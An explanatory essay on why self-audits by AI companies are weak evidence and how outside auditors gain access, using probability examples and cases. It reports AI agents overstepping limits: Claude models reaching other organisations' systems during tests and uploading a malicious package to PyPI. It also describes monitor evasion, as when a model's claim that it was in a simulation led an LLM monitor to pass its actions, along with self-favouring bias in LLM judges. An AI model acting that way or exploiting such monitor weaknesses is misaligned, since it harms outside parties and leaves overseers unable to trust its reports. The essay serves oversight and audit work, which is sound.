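# Why self-auditing systems need independent outside checks, and how auditors get the access to make them

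## What a self-audit is and why its own word is weak evidence

An audit is a documented check of some activity against a set of requirements. Under ISO 19011, the international standard for auditing management systems, the check should be systematic and independent, and should rest on verifiable records, statements of fact or other information (*What Is Auditing?*, a guide from ASQ, an association of quality professionals). In a self-audit, the organisation or system under examination carries out the check itself, using parts that it controls. The statement it then issues about its own compliance is a self-report. The auditee is the party whose claims are in question, whoever does the checking.

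AI companies have provided most of the public detail about advanced AI and its risks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Much of the testing still takes place inside firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company's self-report may well be accurate, but outside readers usually have no way to tell whether it is.

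### Two kinds of self-auditing system

The older kind of self-audit is done by an internal audit function, a department that examines an organisation's controls and reports directly to its board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. For example, if a bank requires two signatures on every large loan, its internal auditors might check the files for two hundred such loans at one branch and tell the board how many lack a second signature. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to the organisation's information, which most outsiders lack.

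The newer kind of self-audit is an automated monitor, software that logs what an AI system does and judges whether those actions broke a rule. These monitors often watch coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on an engineer's behalf. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI built for the agents its own staff use. After a session ends, a second model reads the agent's commands and written reasoning, looking for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. It passes suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Any account OpenAI publishes of how well this works is also a self-report.

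Internal auditors count as independent in their profession's sense. The European Union Agency for Railways uses a definition from ISO's standards, under which auditors can demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. The bank's auditors meet that condition because they do not grant loans. This kind of independence protects the board against a branch manager who hides bad files, but it does much less for a depositor or regulator who doubts the board.

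### First-, second- and third-party checks

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation's own employees examine it. In a second-party audit, a customer, or a contractor acting for the customer, examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is outside the customer-supplier relationship and has no conflict of interest. These are ASQ's definitions, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies them to AI. It classes the work of many corporate AI ethics teams as first-party, a public agency's bias test of a product it is buying as second-party, and the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool before it goes on sale as third-party.

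A consultant hired by the auditee is hard to place in this scheme. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call the consultant a third party, while others would deny that the work is external at all because the auditee pays for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent auditor whom the auditee pays, and "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the auditee did not hire. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, and counts contractors' work as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

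The useful test of an audit's credibility is whether the auditee can steer the result. An outside auditor is therefore a person or body that checks the auditee's claims and that the auditee does not control. Outside auditors that mainly test AI models are usually called evaluators.

### From the event to the reader

Before an outsider reads about an event inside a company, the event has to be recorded, detected, judged and reported.

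An engineer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in one project. The agent opens a folder outside that project and copies a password from it. The log may not record this, because the agent may have used a tool that the log does not cover. An outside reader cannot tell whether the log is complete or whether it is authentic, meaning that the logging software wrote every entry at the time and nobody has since altered or removed any.

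In the next step, detection, the monitor goes through the log and either flags the session or passes over it. If it flags the session, a human reviewer has to judge whether the agent broke a rule. This can be debatable, because the agent may have needed a password to run its tests. The reader doesn't see the sessions the monitor passed over or the reviewer's reasons for clearing flagged ones, and so can't tell whether the company judged them correctly. Finally, somebody writes the report. "No material violations this quarter" might mean that there were none, or that there were some and a manager thought them immaterial. The reader can't see whether the company reported its findings in full. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely lets a reader determine whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

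Each step of a self-audit works only on what the previous step delivered. An honest reviewer judges only the flagged sessions, and an honest author reports only the judgements they receive. Their honesty is therefore no evidence that the earlier steps worked. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, published a summary of their review of an OpenAI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An OpenAI employee could have sincerely written a clean report despite that flaw. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so outside readers have only OpenAI's word that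 the patches work.

### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is one that finds no breach of the rules. It should reassure people only to the extent that a company is more likely to issue it when there was no breach than when there was one. If the company would have issued the same report either way, the report gives no information about whether a breach occurred, however detailed it is.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Write P(breach) for the probability that a reader assigns to a breach before seeing the report, and P(clean | breach) for the probability of a clean report given that a breach occurred. Then:

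P(breach | clean) = P(clean | breach) × P(breach) ÷ (P(clean | breach) × P(breach) + P(clean | no breach) × P(no breach))

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a breach, and the self-audit comes out clean with probability 0.98 when there is no breach and 0.90 when there is one. The probability of a breach and a clean report together is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The total probability of a clean report is 0.18 + 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.964. The chance of a breach after a clean report is therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.964, or about 19%, which is roughly one percentage point lower than the reader's starting estimate.

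Now suppose an outside check comes out clean with probability 0.95 when there is no breach and 0.30 when there is one. The same calculation puts the chance of a breach after a clean result at 0.06 ÷ 0.82, or about 7%. The outside check raises false alarms slightly more often than the self-audit, 5% of the time against 2%, but its clean result is much stronger evidence because a breach would probably have prevented it. All these numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a real company.

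The figure can reach 0.90 without anyone lying. A breach produces an adverse report only if it enters the record, sets off the monitor, is judged a violation by the reviewer and reaches the published text. If 56% of the breaches that reach each step pass it, only about one breach in ten produces an adverse report. Incentives can push the figure higher. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, warns that entities may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of a review, or to sign off early so that a product ships on time.

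By the same arithmetic, an adverse self-report is much stronger evidence than a clean one. On the numbers above, the self-audit reports a breach 10% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there is not. A reader who put the chance of a breach at 20% should therefore raise it to about 56% after an adverse report. Companies' disclosures of their own failures deserve more weight than their assurances for this reason.

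Repeated clean self-audits are weaker evidence than they may appear. If their errors were independent, ten clean self-audits of the same period would lower the chance of a breach to a little under 10%, which is still higher than after one clean outside check. But their errors would not be independent, because a tool missing from the log would be missing in all ten audits, so the later reports add almost nothing.

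Discounting every self-audit is arguably unfair to companies that audit themselves well. Insiders know the system and have the material at hand, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. Some self-audits may have a figure of 0.30, but the reader does not know which. Suppose half of all companies run a self-audit that thorough, and the other half issue a clean report 98% of the time whatever has happened. A clean report from a company known to be in the thorough half would leave a 7% chance of a breach. A reader who cannot tell the halves apart has to average over them, which raises that chance to 14%. The careful company therefore gets only part of the credit for its audit, which gives it a reason of its own to want outside checks. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about the AI market, where less cautious developers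 can make similar safety claims at lower cost. Readers do seem to discount self-audits in general. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that the general public and other outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent.

A second, stronger objection is that being an outsider does not guarantee the 0.30. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body, regularly tested commercial face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that it therefore overlooked a large disparity: the software misidentified white men far less often than Asian and African American people, for whom the rate was as much as 100 times higher. An outside auditor who does not look in the right place, or cannot, will issue clean reports about as readily as the auditee does.

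### The access problem

The company being audited holds the evidence an auditor needs to look in the right place, including the logs, the model, the internal test results and employees' memories of what happened. According to Brundage and colleagues, insiders have the access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

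Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict outside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators who work on their premises might take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times.

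Deborah Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved critical to its product plans. They add that Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Raji also told Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that internal audits rarely become public, and that some companies had used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outside auditors from gathering data.

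In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, work inside the company for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Each ground is reasonable on its face, but could also be used to withhold a file that would merely embarrass the company, and an auditor who has not seen the file cannot tell which kind it is. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column, asks for a line between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment, which can only be drawn if somebody other than the company sees the material.

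The same uncertainty applies to interviews with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI pre-approves the staff with whom Apollo may talk freely, though the company replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. An employee who isn't on the list might know about the gap in the log, or might have nothing to add.

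### Why publishing everything does not solve it

Publishing the evidence would let readers judge it for themselves, but making some of it public would do harm. A full account of how a monitor catches a misbehaving agent could also help an attacker evade the monitor, and logs of real work can contain customers' data.

Much of the rest would mean little to most newspaper readers or members of parliament. Brundage and colleagues argue that safety-relevant details often need expert interpretation, and even experts can be overwhelmed by them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

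Compulsory publication could also make self-audits worse. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told NTIA that firms forced to disclose their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible, since an employee who expects the public to read a memo will write a more guarded one. Even if a company published every file it had, readers would still have to trust that the files were complete and unedited.

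Other industries mostly let a few people see confidential material and have them publish their conclusions. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields that included finance, environmental protection, transport and health care, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to otherwise confidential information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. They wrote in 2022 that access to AI products had proved much harder to get. That has begun to change. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's staff still may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of how its models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

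## How internal monitoring misses problems without anyone hiding them

### The case for internal audit

Internal auditors can do several things that outsiders find hard. They know how the company works, and they stay long enough to check whether managers fixed the faults listed in last year's report. They use the company's own secured machines, so sensitive files don't have to leave the building. They can also start quickly. In a 2025 proposal on frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews of a new problem that take six to eight weeks.

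Internal auditors can also act before release. AI companies use new models internally before the public sees them, and Gomez and colleagues observe that outside checks mostly do not cover this period. An internal auditor who finds a serious fault then can take it to the board while there is still time to delay the launch.

Under the proposal, a chief audit executive draws up a plan of audits, typically for the next twelve months, and the board approves it. The audits cover the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. Auditors of a model might test whether people can get round the filters that block dangerous answers. For the surrounding systems, they would check whether the logs record what they should and whether staff could contain an incident. In a governance audit, they check whether the right people approved a release with the right information. Governance audits are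 the cheapest kind, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the US credit bureau Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited.

The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees create the least security risk, but an auditor recruited from the safety team may end up examining controls they helped design. An outside firm brings an established audit method, but it knows less about the company and has to be sent sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues consider the most flexible option to be a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular audits.

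Audit findings also go out of date. High-risk areas typically get one audit a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so three new models might appear between audits. Continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive, removes most of this delay, but it makes the audit depend on automated monitors, which can also miss problems.

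### How many violations reach the report

A simple formula combines the losses at each step between an event and the reader:

share of violations reported = coverage × recall × share disclosed

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the monitor sees. Recall is the share of violations within view that it flags. The share disclosed is the proportion of flagged violations that end up in the report.

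Suppose these are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the company's AI agents commit 100 violations. The monitor covers 60 of them and flags 42, and about 38 appear in the report. Of the 62 missing violations, 40 were outside the monitor's coverage, and another 18 were covered but not flagged. Only about four were flagged but not reported, perhaps because a reviewer wrongly cleared them or thought them too minor to mention. Deliberate withholding would lower the last factor further, but a company's report can miss most violations without it.

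Even with perfect recall and full disclosure, this company would report only 60 violations in 100, because its monitor doesn't cover the other 40. Coverage is also the hardest factor to measure from inside. Engineers can estimate recall by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor flags, but this test works only where the monitor is running. To measure coverage, they need a complete list of the agents' actions from a source other than the monitor.

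The formula also assumes that violations are equally common inside and outside the monitor's view. That may be optimistic, because a company may also have neglected other aspects of the work it forgets to monitor. If violations were twice as common outside the monitor's view, the 60% of activity within view would contain only 43% of the violations, and the company would report about 27 of every 100 violations.

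Anthropic had a coverage failure of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers, filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anyone counting flagged conversations would have seen none from these platforms for about eleven months, whether or not contractors had misused the models.

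### Anthropic's transcript searches

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's task was to retrieve hidden information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open.

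The company found these incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

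This was a failure of coverage. Nobody had read the transcripts that contained the incident, so greater skill in reading transcripts would not have helped. Anthropic's own staff, not METR, discovered the gap while preparing a file for someone else.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

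That is much better evidence than the July scan provided, but it still has limits. An incident that left none of the chosen signs would not have reached the review, and a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how recall can also fail. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later ran the transcript through a monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, itself a language model, accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

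Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem. In another incident, an internal research model eventually noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the case otherwise. The company's new live monitors, built to stop agents escaping their test environments, reliably caught the behaviour in the same transcripts, but they did not exist when the incidents happened.

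The July disclosure also contained an honest error of judgement. Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. It blamed the mistake on its wish to publish promptly. Under the formula, all three incidents would count as fully disclosed, even though the July account of them was too mild.

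### When a model judges its own work

Companies use language models as monitors because people cannot read millions of transcripts. But a model that checks its own work, or the work of a copy, may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate code or a proposed action more favourably when it appears to be their own, changing only how they presented it. In one version, the model rated the item in a fresh conversation. In the other, the item appeared as something the model had just produced, and the researchers asked for a rating as a follow-up. Across ten models, ratings were generally more favourable in the second version.

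The bias was larger for bad work than for good, so the monitors became worse at telling them apart. In the test of code correctness, a monitor rating code in a fresh conversation would score a working piece above a faulty one in about 99 of 100 random pairs. This fell to about 92 when the model rated its own code later in the same conversation, and to 89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In another test, the researchers planted comments in the files that led the model to write insecure code. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve this code when it appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

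Developers could easily overlook this because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by other models or by people. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias in rating code mostly vanished on such examples, so a monitor could do better in testing than in use. At least in the simple tasks they studied, developers can easily remedy the bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a judgement. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents already works separately from the agent, but it also reads the agent's written reasoning, so it might be open to the kind of persuasion that defeated Anthropic's monitor.

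A model can still favour its own answers when it judges them in a fresh conversation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

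The bias also appears when a program can check the answer, which leaves less room for taste than medical answers do. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. They measured how often each model wrongly said that failing code would pass, then divided the rate for its own code by the rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Most models scored above 1, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.8 and GPT-5 at 20.

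GPT-5 was nevertheless the most accurate judge in the experiment, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But its errors fell disproportionately on its own failures, the cases a self-audit is meant to find. A company that checked only its monitor's overall accuracy would not notice this pattern. The result was weaker on a test of following simple instructions. All but one of the models had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

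Researchers disagree about how much of this is true self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with a control. For questions where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they compared how strongly it favoured that answer with how strongly it favoured an equally unsuccessful one from another model. On average, the judge's uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some models, especially larger ones, still favoured their own answers after accounting for this uncertainty.

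The direction of the bias varies too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down and three did neither to any measurable degree. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were rating, but that labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score. Khullar's team found that such labels made little difference. A particular model therefore needs to be tested on the task in question before anyone assumes that it favours its own work.

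The finding about hard questions is only partly reassuring for an auditor, though. A monitor that cannot tell whether difficult code is safe will pass the dangerous version whoever wrote it. If the agent wrote dangerous code because it did not recognise the danger, a copy of the agent will probably miss it too, even if the copy has no preference for itself.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

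A second search can help a company estimate how many violations its first search missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch carry marks.

Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 violations in a quarter. A reviewer searches the same quarter without seeing the monitor's results and finds 30, of which 20 are also among the monitor's 40. The reviewer has therefore found half of the violations known from the monitor. If the reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, their 30 must be about half of the total, which makes the total about 60. In general:

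N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here N is the total number of violations, n1 and n2 are the numbers each search found, and m is the number both found. In the example, 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the two searches found 50 different violations, so both missed about 10. The monitor's success rate was 40 out of 60, or about two-thirds.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a violation found by the first search is no more likely than any other violation to be found by the second. Searches that share a blind spot don't meet this condition. Suppose there were 100 violations, and 40 of them involved a tool that the company does not log. Both searches rely on the log, so neither could find any of those 40. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate would still be 60. The company would think it had missed 10 violations when it had missed 50.

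The same thing happens when both searches can see everything but find the same cases difficult. Take 60 violations, of which 30 are blatant and 30 subtle, and let each search catch 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 30 in all, and they have about 25 in common, nearly all of them blatant. The formula gives a total of about 37. Since the searches found about 35 different violations between them, only one or two seem to be missing, when in fact 25 are. The large overlap looks like a sign of thoroughness, but it arises because both searches are good at the same easy cases. (Searches that divide the work between them have the opposite effect. Their overlap is too small, so the estimate comes out too high.)

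The formula's estimate for Anthropic's incidents deserves little weight. The July scan found three incidents, and the search of 481 million transcripts found four, including those three. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that the two searches together missed nothing. But four incidents are too few for a reliable estimate, Anthropic already knew about all of them when it ran the larger search, and it relied on AI for much of the searching both times. The breadth of the larger search is better evidence than the overlap that there were no other such incidents.

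Using another company's model might make a second search more independent, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and that this inflates scores especially for models from the judge's own provider, which is a reason to use an outside model. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on several sets of human preferences, errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to make errors in the same places.

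Searching different evidence is more promising. For example, a record of outgoing network connections could reveal a test that reached the internet, even if its transcript was missing from the set that the company searched. People could also read a random sample of sessions, including ones that the monitor had passed. An outside auditor is well placed to choose such checks because they did not design the monitor and may not share its designers' assumptions about where problems will appear. But an auditor who works only from the company's list of transcripts will miss whatever the list leaves out, even if the company drew it up in good faith.

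## How self-reports are manipulated and misused

A company that wants to hide violations can use the same gaps that lead honest monitors to miss them. It can leave activity out of the audit, define a violation so narrowly that the conduct no longer counts, alter the record, publish only favorable test results, or show inspectors a product that behaves better than the one it sells. These manipulations affect different stages of auditing and reporting, so a check that catches one may miss another. For example, an auditor who confirms that nobody has edited a log can still miss work that the company never logged.

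### Scope, definitions and records

A company can narrow an audit's scope without making a false statement. HireVue, which sells software for interviewing and assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA and controlled what the audit covered. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame its auditors' questions in what they called a "cooperative audit". Auditors need a company's help to understand its product, but a company that helps choose the questions can steer auditors away from the ones it would fail. Readers can allow for a narrow scope only if the audit report lists what was left out.

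A company can also record some conduct accurately and then decide that it broke no rule. For example, it might forbid its AI agents "unauthorised access" to other organisations' systems, but count access as unauthorised only if the agent knew that it lacked permission. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July that it could have left out under this definition, because it thought at the time that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Deliberate misuse of definitions is hard to document, because a definition written to avoid a finding can look just like one written for clarity. Timing is probably the best clue, since a definition that a company published before an incident deserves more trust than one it adopted afterwards.

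Altering the record is cruder and sometimes leaves traces. From about 2008 to 2012, Chinese cities reported their own totals of "Blue Sky Days", days on which an air pollution index met a set cutoff. A 2014 study by Ghanem and Zhang found manipulation in the form of bunching at that cutoff, according to a discussant's slides from ABFER, an association of finance and economics researchers in Asia. Bunching means that suspiciously many days just met the cutoff and suspiciously few just missed it. Weather does not produce a gap at an administrative cutoff, so the pattern suggests that people changed the numbers. Outsiders can run this test using only published figures, but it would not catch an official who lowered every reading by the same proportion, because that leaves no gap.

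Delve is a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor reviews a firm's security controls. In *Delve*, an anonymous group of former customers called DeepDelver (2026) accused the start-up of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. The group examined 494 reports and claimed that 493 were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. These claims are unproven. According to Inc.'s summary of the group's account, the investigation began after a few hundred clients received messages saying their reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet, and Delve's leadership denied there had been a breach.

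If the allegation is true, a client reading only its own report would have had little reason to be suspicious. The repetition became visible when somebody could compare hundreds of reports. Tamper-evident records reveal edits made after evidence is filed, so they would not have caught this alleged fabrication, which happened earlier.

### Publishing the best of many results

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a company builds 27 variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them once. The test has some random error, so a few variants score well above their true level and a few well below it. If the company publishes only the highest score, it publishes the result with the most luck in it. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the average published score is:

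published score = true level + e(N) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random error, and e(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. e(N) is 0 for a single test and rises to 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best score among 27 equally good variants is therefore, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level.

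The same method can make a model look safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts, and a company tests it in 27 slightly different but equally valid ways, with 200 attempts each. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the lowest of the 27 will be around 6%. The company can truthfully say that its test produced that figure.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented private testing at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and made public only one, which appeared in second place. It tested another 16 on the leaderboard's section for models that interpret images. Google had ten private variants between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Although an outside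 organisation ran the test and members of the public voted, the provider still chose which model's score to publish.

The researchers did not have the private variants' final scores, so they could not establish that Meta published the highest one. To test how much luck alone could matter, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the leaderboard's organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is roughly 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, which is more than the 17-point gap between the two copies.

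Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the scores are not evidence that the copies perform differently. With a σ of 11, the scores of two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But selective reporting is a problem even when the copies perform equally well, because identical models can receive different scores, and a company that is free to choose will report the higher one.

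Arena has a better reply about the size of the effect. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new users vote on the released model. Under the formula for equally good variants, 11 points from 50 tests would mean a σ of about five. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how noisy the scores are when first published. That noise depends on the number of votes, and four times as many would halve it.

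Arena also objects that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* relied on an arbitrary spread of scores. The simulation is a weak part of the paper's case. One passage gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from testing ten. If the variants are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, the expected gains are about 21 points for 20 variants and 17 for ten.

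In practice the variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is a benefit of the system. If the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of τ, luck accounts on average for σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average variant. With σ and τ both at 10 points, the best of 27 would lead by about 28 points, of which 14 would reflect real quality and 14 would disappear in a fresh test. A reader who knows neither the number of variants nor how much they differ cannot make this correction.

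The paper's authors have a stake in the dispute because they submitted private variants for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard. Arena denies that it favours large companies. It says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. In its initial response on social media, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that this missed the main point, since a company could submit dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

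Arena has since said it will mark some scores as provisional. If more than ten models were in private testing in parallel, the label will stay until the released model has 2,000 new votes. New votes are a good way to correct for luck because they played no part in choosing the winner. But they do not show how many other variants the company tried, and they are available only if the test continues after release. A company that publishes one figure from an internal safety test may never run that test again.

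### China's automated air monitors

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how inaccurate self-reports are by comparing them with an independent measure. From 2013, for example, China's government built about 1,500 automated monitoring stations across 367 cities, which made it much harder for local officials to change readings before publication.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after they switched to automated monitoring, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Cities switched on different days, and the air had no reason to become dirtier on the day the reporting method changed, so a sudden rise in the figures would point to a change in reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% immediately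 and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the old ones had shown only about 74% of the true level (100 ÷ 135).

Some of that gap may not be fraud, because automation also replaced imperfect equipment and procedures. Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in more polluted cities, which fits deliberate manipulation, since officials there have more to hide. It was also worse in poorer cities, which could equally be due to poor instruments.

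Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held when they accounted for the weather in several different ways. They also checked aerosol optical depth, a measure of haze that does not come from the cities' monitors. It showed no jump in the full sample and only an economically insignificant one in a sub-sample, as one would expect if the reports had changed without a change in the air.

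The false figures probably affected how people protected themselves. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Residents who had trusted the earlier reports may have gone without protection they would otherwise have bought.

Automation did not end the problem permanently. The ABFER slides discuss a newer study in which a later reform led to collusive ties and renewed under-reporting through the procurement of monitoring. An independent measure needs continuing protection from the people whose performance it records, which is one reason auditors' conflicts of interest matter.

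### Volkswagen's special version for the test

The Chinese figures went wrong after the air reached the instruments, whereas Volkswagen made its cars run cleaner whenever they were tested. Its software detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. An auditor could have checked every laboratory record and found it genuine. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

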